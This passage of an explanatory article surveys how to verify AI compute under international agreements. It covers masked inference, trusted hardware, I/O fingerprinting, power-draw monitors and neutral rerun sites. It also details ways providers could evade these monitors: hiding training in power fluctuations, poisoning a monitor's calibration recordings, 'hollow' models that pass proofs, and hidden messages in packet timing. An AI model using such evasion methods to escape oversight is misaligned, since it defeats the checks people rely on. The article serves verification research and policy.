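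The main drawback is the amount of data transferred. The server sends about 13.8 MB for each token of Qwen3-32B, or 6.9 GB for a 500-token answer. It also sends the results for the prompt, so a 4,096-token prompt would delay the first token by about seven minutes on a 1 Gbit/s connection. A customer with a small GPU and a copy of the weights on disk can avoid this transfer by processing the prompt locally. The laptop stores 1.65 GB if it reuses its secret row choices, but changing them for every request requires 256 GB of encoded weights.

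Maverick can also hide the prompt. The customer adds a random-looking mask to each vector and removes the mask's effect from the result. For example, to multiply 5 by 3 privately, the customer sends 5 + 37 = 42, receives 126 and subtracts 3 · 37 = 111, leaving 15. The masks come from another code, so the customer can compute their effect from stored tables. The prompt's secrecy depends on a standard cryptographic assumption, learning parity with noise.

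This mode needs an exchange of messages for each multiplication, or 257 exchanges per token for Qwen3-32B. With a round trip of 10 milliseconds, the messages alone would take 2.6 seconds per token. Merbaum and colleagues therefore suggest using it inside a data center, where a trusted GPU sends work to untrusted ones. On two H200s, this mode generated 18 to 22 tokens per second with a 72-billion-parameter model, not counting the time to prepare the masks.

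Gupta, Katz and Miers's system also hides the prompt and uses far less storage, but it requires two servers that do not collude and a trusted party to set it up. Neither system can protect secret weights. In Maverick, for instance, a customer who saw the inputs and outputs of a 5,120-column matrix for about 5,120 tokens could usually work out the whole matrix.

### Trusted hardware

Confidential computing can protect both the weights and the prompt with much less computation than a cryptographic proof. The processor encrypts the data in its memory and signs a statement identifying the program it has loaded. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a service in which only servers whose signed statements identify a trusted program can read the data.

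Users must then trust the company that designed the chip, the factory that made it and whoever manages its secret keys. They must also trust that nobody has physically broken into the chip. This is a lot to assume when the data center's owner is under suspicion. The AViD summary warns that current versions offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and generally can't handle models with several terabytes of weights. Song adds that these versions don't cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

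### Computation that nobody reported

Suppose two rival companies agree to run only models that have passed a safety test, and each reports every request it serves. A verifier could rerun every reported request, find every output correct and still miss a forbidden model running on the same chips. A cryptographic proof has the same limitation, because, as Song explains, it shows that the provider has a correct record of a computation but not what else the provider's GPUs were doing.

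*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking declared work from looking for undeclared work in known or hidden data centers. Rerunning and proofs address only the declared work. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) uses a country's electricity consumption to look for hidden data centers and relies on inspections to check declared ones.

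In a known data center, one solution is to record all traffic in and out. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a device on every outside connection that hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the provider keeps the data. The verifier later picks some hashes, and the provider must send the matching data to a secure site and show that its declared workloads produced it. If 0.1% of the records are false, checking 3,200 at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

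Neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied. Optical splitters copy the light in the cables, so the provider can see every bit that reaches the verifier and confirm that those bits contain only the correct hashes. The device also removes places to hide messages, such as the exact timing of packets and unused choices in their headers. It replaces those choices with random numbers that the two sides generate together.

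The device would catch an undeclared model that answered outside customers. It wouldn't directly stop a provider from training a model inside the data center, although it should make the result hard to send out. It also relies on inspectors to make sure no cable or radio bypasses it. Rerunning has to be precise too, because any differences it tolerates leave room for hidden messages in the model's answers.

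Power meters can give some evidence of what a provider is computing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much work a provider could hide from a meter. Suppose the declared work could use anything from 0.8 to 1.2 kilowatt-hours, depending on the number format, the data and the clock speed. A provider can do it with 0.8 and use the other 0.4 for hidden work without raising suspicion. If the hidden work uses a format that needs half as much energy per operation as the declared work, the provider can hide as many operations as it declares.

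For NVIDIA A100s, the worst-case bound on hidden work is 116% of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared format. One known schedule hides at least 41%. A verifier can tighten the bound by rerunning the declared work under the same conditions to measure how much energy it needs. With this and other restrictions, the bound falls to 5.9%, which in a data center with 100,000 chips is still the capacity of 5,900 chips.

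The calculation assumes that the declared work took place, which a meter can't confirm. Even a proof may not show how much computing the work took. Kimpson and colleagues cite a finding that a "hollow" model can pass proofs of inference with little computing. For example, a provider could commit to a huge model whose weights are mostly zero. Its proofs would be valid, but running the model would take little computing, leaving the chips free for other work.

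A meter can also detect changes in the pattern of use. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current drawn by one H200 GPU during declared inference and idle time, then used a monitor that raised an alarm when the current differed from those recordings. The monitor detected all 188 periods of training hidden between stretches of inference, after a median of three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The test covered only one GPU and a small model. Undeclared inference would presumably be harder to detect, since it looks much like declared inference.

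The monitor can also fail without warning. In one test, Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed all the training in a run where training and inference shared the GPU, and raised no extra alarms on declared work. The verifier therefore has to be certain of what the chip is doing during those recordings.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated detecting training from a whole data center's power use. A provider could hide training in up to 73% of five-minute observations by varying the amount of work in each step, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small experiments, training an equally good model with this disguise took 93% to 267% more computation, so it would at least slow the provider down.

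### A neutral site or proofs?

If the logs are complete, two rivals could check a random sample of them by rerunning it at a site that both guard, where neither can take out the other's weights or data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a version in which scattered clusters send their inputs and outputs to a central data center, which reruns a small fraction. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), three of eight published proposals for verifying agreements on AI include rerunning declared workloads.

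A neutral site needs little computation. One GPU can rerun a model like Qwen2.5-32B 3,200 times in less than half an hour, at half a second per rerun. Providers can keep serving their usual floating-point models. The site can also repeat parts of a training run, which proofs of inference do not cover.

The main objection is that each side must bring its most valuable secrets to a building shared with a rival. The site also needs computers that both sides trust. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of chip verification methods, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. If one side designed the chips, the other may fear that the chips will leak its weights or falsify the results. Badash, Boneh and colleagues have a method for reproducing NVIDIA's arithmetic on ordinary processors, which would widen the choice of hardware but is slow.

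Nobody has yet shown that a mutually secured cluster would withstand a determined state. Baker and colleagues say such clusters still have to be built, and they also want tests for code and data designed to fool a partial rerun. They expect states to be able to verify agreements eventually, but think the technical methods could probably be circumvented until research makes substantial progress.

With zero-knowledge proofs, the weights never leave the provider, and the two sides don't need a neutral third party if both trust the cryptography and the software.

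Proving need not take much compute when the verifier checks only a sample. FlashProve would take about eight GPU-hours to produce 3,200 proofs if each request and its reply fit into one of its 1,024-token windows, and if its looser test for whole replies takes as long as the default one. A bigger problem is that exact proofs require the provider to serve an integer model all the time. The looser test may avoid this, but it also leaves more room for cheating. Sable's exact proofs gradually reveal the weights, so rivals could not use Sable in its present form.

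For inference alone, proofs are better between rivals because they don't require the shared building and its chips. An agreement that also limits training would still need reruns, at least until proofs of large training runs become practical. Both methods need complete logs and physical monitoring. The AViD summary says that a chip's own signed statements are probably not enough when a hostile state controls the data center, and that outside measurements may be harder to manipulate.

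*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, has a treaty body coordinate continuous on-site verification and reruns of declared workloads. If that body decides the available methods can't give enough assurance, the chips must be switched off, and inspectors or other approved methods must confirm that they stay off.
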